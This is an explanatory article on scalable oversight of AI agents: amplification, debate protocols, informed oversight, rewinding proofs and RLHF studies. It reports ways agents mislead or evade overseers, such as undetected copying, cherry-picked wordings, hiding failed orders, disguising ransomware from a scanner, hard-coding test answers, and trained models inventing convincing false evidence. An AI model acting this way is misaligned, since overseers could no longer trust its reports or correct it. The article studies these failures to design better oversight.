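Suppose the assisted overseer can always judge an agent 20% more capable than her assistant. This modest gain compounds, so the agent is about 8.9 times as capable as the first one after 12 steps and passes a tenfold improvement at step 13, when it is about 10.7 times as capable.

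If the gain is 20% at the first step, 10% at the second, 5% at the third, and keeps halving, the agent improves at every step but never becomes more than about 46% more capable than the original agent. If the gain falls more slowly, to 20% divided by the step number, capability has no upper limit, but a tenfold improvement takes about 65,000 steps. A few successful early rounds are therefore weak evidence of how far the process will go.

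The designers also need to notice when a step has been too large. They could plant known faults in some proposals and check whether the overseer catches them. They can't rely on the agent's average rating, because an overseer who can no longer spot faults gives high ratings. Her mistaken verdicts then become training data, and the agent that learns from them helps her with the next set.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

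Christiano later described the loop more generally as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, which alternates capability amplification with distillation. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes distillation as training fast systems to predict increasingly amplified human judgments. In bootstrapped oversight, the consultations are the amplification and training on the ratings is the distillation.

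Distillation usually loses something because the fast model doesn't match the slower combination perfectly. If amplification adds 20% and the fast model keeps 95% of the result, the gain per step is 14%, so a tenfold improvement takes 18 steps. If it keeps only five sixths, there is no gain.

The designers can also have the amplified person inspect the model. In a version Hubinger describes, she does this whenever the model's training target changes. This gives her a chance to catch a fault before the model becomes her assistant.

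### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method at OpenAI on five mathematical puzzles. A short program replaced the human and split each question into easier ones.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where does an item end up after a fixed shuffle happens *k* times? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
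| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Pattern search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Groups in a network | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
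| Shortest path | How many links separate two points? | Find the first point on the route and ask how far the rest is | 24,000 |

In the shuffle puzzle, the program could look up the effect of one shuffle. To find the effect of 13, it queried the network being trained for the effect of six shuffles, queried it again for six more starting from the result, and looked up the effect of the last one. Early in training, the network could not yet give correct answers, so the program could work out the effect of only two or three shuffles. Once the network had learned those answers, the program could handle up to seven shuffles, then up to 15, and so on to 63.

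Four processes ran at the same time. The program answered some questions with the network's help. A second network learned to imitate the program from records of this work. The imitation answered many more questions, also with the first network's help, and the first network learned to give those answers directly. The program itself therefore had to answer relatively few questions, which would matter if a person were doing its job.

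The network learned all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than one trained on correct answers. Its training used about twice as much computing per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the new method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program. The network still practised on a huge number of questions, but the system generated the answers itself.

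The shortest-path puzzle also shows that amplification doesn't need a neat way to divide the question. To find the first point on a route, the program got one candidate by asking the network that same question, and another by asking again or picking a random neighbour. If both were possible first steps, it asked which was closer to the destination and returned that one. The questions form a loop, which can reinforce wrong answers, but here each pass tended to improve on the network's last guess.

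Christiano and colleagues say that amplification needs only a small improvement over a single model. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, the result is still a useful training signal. A 10% gain at each step would compound to a tenfold improvement in 25 steps. They add that copies are easier to organise than human teams, since they can work one after another.

The training questions also have to cover everything the person or program may ask along the way. In the experiments, the researchers chose a mix of questions in which every smaller question had a reasonable chance of appearing. They say that for real work, the designer would be responsible for finding a suitable mix.

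The experiments show that this kind of training can be stable without correct answers from outside. They don't show that people can split real questions usefully, because the puzzles had exact splitting rules, which the researchers wrote themselves. Their example of a harder case is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A person might ask separately about cost, reliability and which districts each design serves, but she would still have to decide how much each matters.

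### Imitating the overseer or earning her approval

The 2018 network learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important uses, designers would instead have to reward the agent based on the amplified system's judgments, as in bootstrapped oversight.

According to a researcher who discussed the matter with Christiano by email, his main worry about imitation was that the amplified overseer may become more capable than the model can ever be. Suppose the engineer and her assistants write a 300-line program and a small model tries to reproduce it. If the model gets each line right 99% of the time, it gets the whole program right only about one time in 20. A program with three wrong lines may not run at all, but it would still score 99% on a measure that counts matching lines.

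Under approval, the same model might learn to write a simpler, 40-line program that does most of the job. At the same accuracy, it would get every line right about two times in three. The engineer would rate a modest program that works above a failed ambitious one, so the model would learn to stay within its abilities.

The researcher who reported this suggested that imitation could still work if the overseer simplified her answers, as a teacher does for a child. She could raise the difficulty until the model stops learning, go back a little, and try another way of teaching it. This might work, but she would have to find out what the model can learn, whereas training on approval determines that through the model's own trial and error.

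In the same exchange, William Saunders said he thought approval was easier to test with human teams, partly because of how large the trees of consultation need to be. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it would work.

The safety advantage of imitation may also be smaller than it looks, because some problems seem to require searching for whatever wins approval. Suppose the engineer's best way to design a table is to have her assistants generate a thousand layouts and keep the one she likes most. A model that imitates her then learns to produce the layout she would pick, even when she would pick it because its description misled her.

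### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Designers who train an agent on approval must still choose how far ahead it plans for itself. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, leaves planning ahead to the overseer. They also describe versions between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent counts its rewards over the next *M* actions and relies on the overseer's forecast for everything after that. In their grid world, a longer horizon tended to improve the agent's performance but also made it more likely to block the camera. When they made the forecast less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, though some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

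The overseer's forecast can come from several sources. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the rating comes from | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | It learns only plans she could complete |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | It can learn plans she understands but couldn't carry out |
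| A stronger predictor makes the forecast for her | It can learn plans that only the predictor understands |
| She finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | It may steer her into completing a trick without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | It can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | It learns as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

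An overseer who consults an agent is close to the third row. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with their loan task, where the agent was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well a summary will score. Traders may notice nationality hidden in the wording and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning the reason. The overseer then gives a high rating to a summary she would have rejected if she had noticed the nationality herself. In bootstrapped oversight, she should therefore ask the agent how well an action will turn out, why it would work, and what is wrong with it.

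Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but that the explanation can make it easier to win a high rating for a bad action. Their method doesn't prevent single-step tricks. In their coding task, for example, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

They advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small, and they don't know how small. An engineer can judge a proposal to change one database query more easily than a proposal to redesign the whole database, but then has many more proposals to judge.

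The short horizon also makes an agent less likely to learn to evade a monitor when designers train against it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code and lowers the reward. An agent trained on long-term results might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A short-sighted agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer, even if she has never thought about ransomware.

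In 2025 they did not recommend the method for systems of the time, because it reduces performance somewhat and developers could usually detect and fix such tricks. They saw it as preparation for systems whose tricks people might miss.

### Training forecasts on later forecasts

The overseer will often ask questions whose answers nobody can check for months, such as whether a change will make the software harder to maintain. An agent that has only received rewards soon after answering may give her an impressive answer instead of an accurate one. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests dividing a long forecast into short ones.

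In his example, the developers want to know in August who will win an election in November. The model has a good record on forecasts of up to a month. In August they ask it to predict its September answer, in September they ask it to predict its October answer, and in October they ask it who will win. They reward the August and September forecasts for matching the next month's forecast, and the October forecast for matching the result. If each forecaster expects the next to try to be accurate, its best strategy is to forecast the result as well as it can.

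Biases can build up along the chain. Suppose the true chance of a win is 50%, and the model tends to add two percentage points to whatever it expects. Its estimate is then 52% in October, 54% in September and 56% in August. Training should reduce this, because each gap becomes visible a month later and lowers the reward. Arun's analysis suggests that the same bias could add up steadily under one common scoring rule and grow exponentially under another.

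Arun presents no experiments and sets several conditions. The developers must keep control of the rewards until the end, and the model must believe that they will use them. The forecasts should have little effect on the result, or the model may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. He also warns against training another system to get good forecasts from this one.

That warning limits how bootstrapped oversight could use the method. If the overseer rated a proposal by its recursive forecast, the agent would in effect be learning from long-term results again. The method seems better suited to testing the agent as an adviser on questions whose outcomes its answers can't influence. The method also compares the last forecast with a real result, but many of the overseer's questions, such as whether a plan is fair to customers, never get one.

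### Letting the agent decide when to ask

With random audits, the overseer is as likely to spend time on a routine proposal as on a dangerous one. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that learns when to ask for help. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and she chose to oversee.

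The agent and the human receive the same reward, which falls by a large amount for an unsafe action and by a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. In the grid world, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If a correction is certain to be safe, asking and overseeing carry a combined penalty of 0.2, so they are worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%.

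The grid-world agent had learned efficient routes before the researchers put lava across them. The simulated human had no information about the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The two still learned to cooperate. Unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and the use of oversight fell from about half of steps to 28.2%.

In a second test, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human in office and household tasks. In one task, a user asked the agent to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

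Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, the human doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting where it used to ask. In their experiments this follows almost immediately, because the agent and the human share a reward. The result is less reassuring for an agent whose aims differ from the human's. They give weaker guarantees for aims that differ slightly, and say that tests with real people are still needed. They also marked the risky points in advance for these experiments, and nobody can do that for most real work.

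The agent's questions add to the overseer's workload. Suppose 5% of the database agent's proposals are risky, and the agent asks at the rates found in the second test. The engineer would then judge about 8.7% of its proposals, and more than two fifths of those would be safe. If the agent asked about its replies equally often, she would spend about seven minutes per action, according to the time formula, compared with 37 seconds for random audits at 1%.

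She would still need random audits, because an agent that learns only from the cases it chose to raise gets no correction when it wrongly thinks something is safe. In 10,000 proposals, an agent with the same record would miss about three of the 500 risky ones. At an audit rate of 1%, she would find about one miss in every 330,000 proposals.

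## When the agent knows something the overseer does not

A random audit catches a bad proposal only if the engineer recognises that it is bad. She may miss it even if she is more capable than the agent, because the agent may know a relevant fact that she doesn't.

In his argument about "adequate oversight", Christiano points out that an overseer who is better than the agent at almost everything can still miss something the agent knows. While looking for an action that will get a high rating, the agent may find a clever reason why a particular action would score well. When the overseer examines that action herself, she may not think of the same reason. For example, if she discovers 90% of the relevant facts about a proposal and the agent independently discovers 50%, about 5% of the facts are ones the agent knows and she doesn't.

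The problem gets worse when the agent chooses both the action and the argument for it, because it can then search for a pair in which the argument leads the overseer away from the missing fact. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect in AI systems that do safety research. Training favours work that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes may also look unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with human colleagues less useful.

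### The copied essay

In another of Christiano's examples, an agent must write an original essay using the books in a library. It could copy a passage from an obscure book. The agent knows which book it used, but the overseer might have to compare the essay with every book in the library to find out. If she gives the copied essay a high rating, training teaches the agent to copy. She may be a far better critic and writer than the agent and still fail to catch it copying, because copying is much easier than detecting a copy.

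Informed oversight requires that the overseer can learn everything the agent knows that bears on the rating. This is stricter than the condition on the size of each training step, which compared the agent and the assisted overseer by a single number for ability. The essay's overseer could easily meet that condition and still be unable to learn something relevant that the agent knows.

Giving a low rating to every action the overseer doesn't understand may not be enough, for two reasons Christiano gave in a discussion of the problem. First, some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that never takes them will be much less useful. More assistance might eventually reveal the reasons, but by then the agent may be proposing actions that are even harder to explain. Second, every action has some consequences the overseer can foresee and some she can't, so she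 doesn't know which actions to mark down.

Training may select for an agent's proposals whose consequences are hard to see. The overseer also makes decisions with unforeseen consequences when she works alone, but she doesn't choose them for that reason.

### Ways to inform the overseer

The most direct remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with its action. In the essay example, she might see the agent open the book and copy the passage. The wiki page *informed oversight* explains that she could then use all the information the agent has, but only if she understands something about how its mind works.

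Christiano's later example of an agent defending a computer network shows how hard it can be for an overseer to learn what an agent knows. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not notice an attack. The agent learned to interpret such traffic from a huge amount of training data. The overseer could study the same data, but nobody knows how to guarantee that she would learn everything the agent did.

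A further difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that training tries many variations of the agent and keeps those that earn high ratings, so it might select a line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in the overseer's judgment. The agent's thoughts could then be about some unrelated subject, and an overseer who examined them would find no plan to mislead her.

Another remedy, suggested by Christiano and discussed in William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to score the agent by the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the copied essay would get 0.9 if the overseer didn't know about the copying and 0.1 if she did, and a full explanation adds a bonus of 0.5. The agent would score 0.6 if it admitted the copying and 0.9 if it kept quiet. A bonus above 0.8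 would give admitting it the higher score, but the agent would then gain almost as much from explaining its work as from doing it well.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty larger when detection is less likely. If the overseer can compare each essay with 1,000 books out of a million, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the source of a copied essay. A penalty of 1,000 then has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 with certain detection. This would work on an agent that calculates expected scores correctly. But an agent that learns by trial and error might copy about 1,000 essays before its first penalty, and if the chance were one in a billion, it might never receive one. Someone also has to estimate the chance of detection to set the penalty.

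The wiki page mentions one more idea, for a puzzle in which the agent should produce a random output but could produce one that only looks random. The overseer could reward the agent for generating its output in a provably random way. This helps in that puzzle but doesn't seem to apply to very different tasks such as essay writing.

### A long argument with one false step

Debate might also inform the overseer, because an opponent who knows what the agent knows has a reason to tell her. Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

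They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend F, a statement that both debaters know is false. He picks another statement, A, which neither of them knows to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The claims "A" and "if A then F" together imply F, which is false, so one of them must be wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong. If A is false, only the first is wrong, because in logic "if A then F" counts as true whenever A is false. The honest debater knows that there is a mistake but can only guess which claim contains it.

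Each claim can then be split in the same way. To defend A, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. He defends the second of the original two claims in the same way, using another uncertain statement, C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and after 20 there are more than a million. A judge who follows one path through ten rounds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

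The judge can't reject every long argument whose opponent says "there is a mistake, but I don't know where", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Checking a few steps is also unlikely to help the judge tell a correct argument from an obfuscated one, since almost every step in the obfuscated argument holds too.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding the factors is much harder than checking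 the proof that the test works.

The researchers had more trouble with the physics problems in their experiments, which involved objects such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, the researchers had around 30 claims after writing out less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

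Before these tests, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show a judge that she could trust an enormous argument by guiding her through small parts of it. The proofs behind this hope assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what she could verify with the same computing power. In practice, an argument has to be short enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough to hold even if it contains a few.

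Bootstrapped oversight has the same problem when the engineer asks a question that the agent can't answer reliably. In the comments, the researchers said that an amplification tree with this fault can look like a good one unless someone unpacks the whole tree. They also think that many important decisions can't be supported by short or robust enough arguments. Years of experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in an answer, even if the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

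### Making one side give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a claim. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely things are to be true. After Alice has stated her answer and Bob has given his first estimate, each round goes as follows:

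1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the present claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. She splits the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system draws a set of true and false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the present claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
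5. She chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the system compares that verdict with Bob's last estimate. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his earlier view that the whole claim is false, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscation hasn't helped her.

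The main theorem has two halves. If Alice knows the correct answer to every question in her argument, and the argument is stable in the sense explained below, she can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

however much computing power Bob has. Here *d* is the number of levels of splitting, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. The theorem allows a small chance of failure over the choice of question. In the other half, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most

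P / ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η (eta) is as small as one likes, though making it smaller costs Bob more computing. So Alice does better by being right. From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that an Alice who has settled on her best strategy, given that Bob will respond as well as he can, answers almost all questions correctly when stable arguments are available.

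An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 40 out of 60 do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be flawed to overturn the claim. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 4% chance of failing, so ρ is 4. A proof with 40 steps that must all be right could have a 40% chance of failing at the same error rate, so its ρ is 40.

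The honest Alice needs a stable argument because Bob can defeat an unstable one by doubting each part slightly. Without stability, the protocol rejects some correct arguments, but Bob can still win against incorrect ones. One of the researchers who ran the 2020 experiments later suggested that the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

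A version of the paper from July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, because a mistake in the earlier definition had led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected result still leaves a good deal open:

- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way.
- Bob needs more computing than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.
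- A useful training signal may take about ρ^d debates. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.
- The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also don't know whether stability is necessary, or how often real arguments have it. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims, which tend to be delicate, with computer-checkable proofs, and use the new protocol for claims based on a lot of noisy evidence. The protocol doesn't correct systematic errors by the human judge.

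### Rewinding the agent

An overseer can save an AI agent's state and return the agent to that point later, which she can't do with a person. In their rules for debate, Barnes and Christiano proposed keeping a copy of a debater from the moment it made an ambiguous statement, so that its opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses rewinding as the basis of a proof system with a single agent that may be lying.

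Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 customer complaints and reports that most are about late deliveries, when only 4,000 are. To support its report, the agent would have to mislabel more than 1,000 complaints. If the engineer read 44 complaints chosen at random and checked the agent's labels, she would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one false label. But if the agent labeled each complaint only when she asked about it, it could label all 44 correctly even though its report was false.

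The protocol prevents this in four steps:

1. The agent reports a result and prepares a record of the whole calculation, including every human judgment it relied on. It encodes the record so that an inconsistency anywhere affects many places.
2. The verifier asks for a few symbols from the record. Before each question, she returns the agent to the moment when it had just finished the record, so its answer can't depend on her other questions.
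3. She uses these symbols to check that the calculation leads to the reported result.
4. She picks a few of the claimed human judgments at random and makes those judgments again herself.

The record may be far too long to send, but the agent never has to send it.

The main assumption is that the calculation is robust, meaning that changing a small share ε of the human judgments wouldn't change the result. Guan and colleagues prove that a correct report always passes, and that a false one passes at most one time in three, even if the agent has unlimited computing power. The chance of a false report passing ten independent runs is less than 1 in 59,000. The number of human judgments the verifier needs in each run grows with 1/ε, but for a fixed ε it doesn't grow with the size of the calculation.

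The experiments used an image classifier in place of a human judge. The classifier identified a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The calculation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these guesses. The verifier needed a median of only about 76 guesses, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Looking up guesses in a table was so fast that the verifier saved time only when the vote included more than about seven million of them. It would save time on much smaller votes if each judgment took more work. In the largest tests, the agent's part took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation.

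A small number of checks was enough only because the vote was robust, as about 30% of the guesses would have had to change to alter the result. If changing 1% could alter it, the same formula would require about 2,800 checks. Random checking saves nothing on a 1,024-step argument that fails if any one step is false. Rewinding therefore helps an overseer trust a conclusion drawn from many pieces of evidence, but the overseer still has to search an obfuscated argument step by step.

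Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the agent can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that works with files, websites or other agents would have many such places. The method also treats human judgments as correct by definition. If the engineer misunderstands what counts as a late delivery, the protocol will confirm a total based on her misunderstanding.

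### When the person checking can make mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a person deciding whether to accept a claim from a language model. She can't see inside the model and may make mistakes when she checks its answers. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, she chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and she carries out the check. Each passed check adds to the evidence. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a level set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds.

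Anyone using the protocol has to supply two figures for each round: how often a check could pass a false claim, and how often the person might carry out the check wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given these figures, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model says. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, across all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

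These two results work against each other. Suppose a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule meets its 1,000 requirements, and a bad schedule would break at least 5% of them. If she checks requirements at random, the schedule must pass 59 checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. But if she wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, a perfect schedule has only about a 55% chance of passing all 59. She would have to cut her error rate to 0.1% to raise this to 94%. If a bad schedule might break just one requirement, she would need about 3,000 random checks, so checking all 1,000 requirements once would be quicker.

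Smaller checks may still be worthwhile because people do them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Using assumed figures for mental effort, they find that five small randomised checks meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

They also ran simulations in which a second language model took the person's place, on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some combinations of task and models, but not for others. In two further tests, the checking model rejected most of the wrong answers that they had told the other model to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliable a human checker would be.

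The engineer could use this protocol when she consults her agent, but only some of its answers would count as evidence. If she asks which line of code fetches the address, she can check the answer. Asking the agent to clarify its plan may help her choose the next question, but Zhang and colleagues don't count the answer as evidence. For a claim such as "this change will be fair to customers", it is hard to see how anyone could work out the chance that a false claim would pass.

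### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives the overseer a simple way to see the agent's thoughts without understanding its internal structure. If the agent in the essay example wrote that it was going to copy from a certain book, the overseer could look the book up.

However, the written reasoning may leave out what mattered. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' reasoning omitted factors that had biased their answers, and warn that explanations optimised to sound plausible may mislead readers. They therefore ask the person to check an explanation's claims and not to rely on it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

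Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the agent admits to copying, the overseer knows where to look, but she learns little if it doesn't mention copying.

Using the agent's reasoning in ratings could also make that reasoning less informative. If the engineer lowers a rating whenever the agent admits to a shortcut, training may teach the agent to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them. Saunders described the same problem with rewarding explanations. The engineer could instead use the reasoning only to decide which proposals to investigate, but she would then have to ignore relevant information when rating an action unless she could confirm it in some other way.

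## When the assistant misleads the overseer or shares its mistakes

Even if the engineer can follow every answer her agent gives, she may still reach a bad verdict if the agent chose its words to raise its rating, or if it made an honest mistake that every other copy she consults makes too. These problems need different remedies. An agent that isn't trying to flatter her will still repeat a mistake it doesn't know about, and consulting very different advisers won't help much if each has learned what she likes to hear.

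### Judging a plan before it can change the judge

Researchers call it "wireheading" when an agent takes control of the signal it is supposed to earn. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, distinguishes an easy version of this problem from a hard one. In the easy version, an agent that maximises its predicted reward gains by interfering with whatever supplies the reward. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score each plan with its current goal function. A plan to rewrite that function then scores badly, because it achieves nothing the current function rewards.

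In the hard version, the score is how much a person likes the plan, so the agent can raise the score by manipulating the person. Approval-directed agents use the same remedy, with the current overseer as the judge.

Byrnes restated this comparison in his 2026 essay. In the database example, the agent might propose a dashboard that hides failed orders from the engineer. This is a good plan for an agent that maximises the ratings she will give next month, because she will be pleased with what she sees. But if she judges the plan today, she reads that it would hide failed orders and gives it a low rating.

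Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. He gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh and wants Hugh to think he is honest. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking so, but while planning the trick he imagines Hugh disapproving, so he drops the plan. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the arrangement is compatible with high intelligence, though he doesn't claim to know how to build it. A reader objected that nothing corrects the imagined Hugh if his approval drifts away from what is good. Bootstrapped oversight uses audits to correct this kind of drift, but they correct only the errors that the real overseer notices.

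In 2014, a commenter suspected that Christiano's agent would manipulate its overseer just as a learner that maximises only its next reward would. Christiano replied with a more exact version of the argument. Suppose action X would raise all the overseer's ratings by 0.2, but the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X.

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |
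| If the agent takes X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The reward learner compares the rewards it would receive, 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it takes X. The approval-directed agent compares ratings within a row. Y is rated 0.1 higher than X in both rows, so the agent takes Y, however likely it thinks X is. This requires the overseer to rate actions that the agent doesn't take.

An action that reverses the overseer's preferences is more troublesome. In another of Christiano's examples, the agent can do nothing or "hack" Hugh. Suppose Hugh normally rates doing nothing 0.9 and hacking 0, but after being hacked would rate doing nothing 0 and hacking 1. If the agent thinks it will hack him with probability P, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − P) and hacking has an expected rating of P. Hacking has the higher expected rating once P is above about 47%, so an agent that expects to hack Hugh has a reason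 to do it.

Christiano's main protections are to make each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and to have the overseer, Hugh, rate each action as if it had not happened. Under the second rule, a Hugh unaffected by the takeover rates both it and doing nothing, giving the takeover 0 and doing nothing 0.9.

Hugh still has to read a description of the action, which the agent may have written. The commenter's example was an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values as he read it. A more ordinary agent could try many descriptions and submit the one that would be rated highest. Suppose the wording of the database proposal shifts the engineer's rating at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the agent chooses from 1,000 wordings, it can expect a rating about 0.16 above the average for the same change. If the engineer asks what is wrong with the plan, the agent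 can search for a well-received answer in the same way.

Another commenter doubted that rating the agent's internal steps would prevent such a search, because each level of approval may just move the problem down a level. Christiano replied that this causes trouble only if there is a goal-directed process beneath the lowest approval-directed level. Designers who train a large network don't choose what is there, so they would need some way to find out.

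Bootstrapped oversight has to rely on predictions of the overseer's ratings, which Demski lists as a remaining problem. Byrnes points out that even one person considers several plans per second, or millions a year, and no human could inspect that many. An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to find actions whose predicted rating is too high.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

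*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that training a model on people's approval can lead it to mislead them. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model usually learns from a program that imitates people's ratings. The models tested had 7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

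In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers and paid the judges more for correct verdicts.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
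|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the question task, they learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one example, a faulty program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

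Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from flaws in the original reward.

The researchers also tried to detect misleading answers from the models' internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

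The judges in these experiments had no AI assistant. One might have helped them, but if it had been trained on the same hurried verdicts, it could have learned the same habits. When the engineer asks her agent whether its program is correct, she is asking a model that was rewarded in training for answers that seemed correct to people like her.

### How persuasive recent systems are

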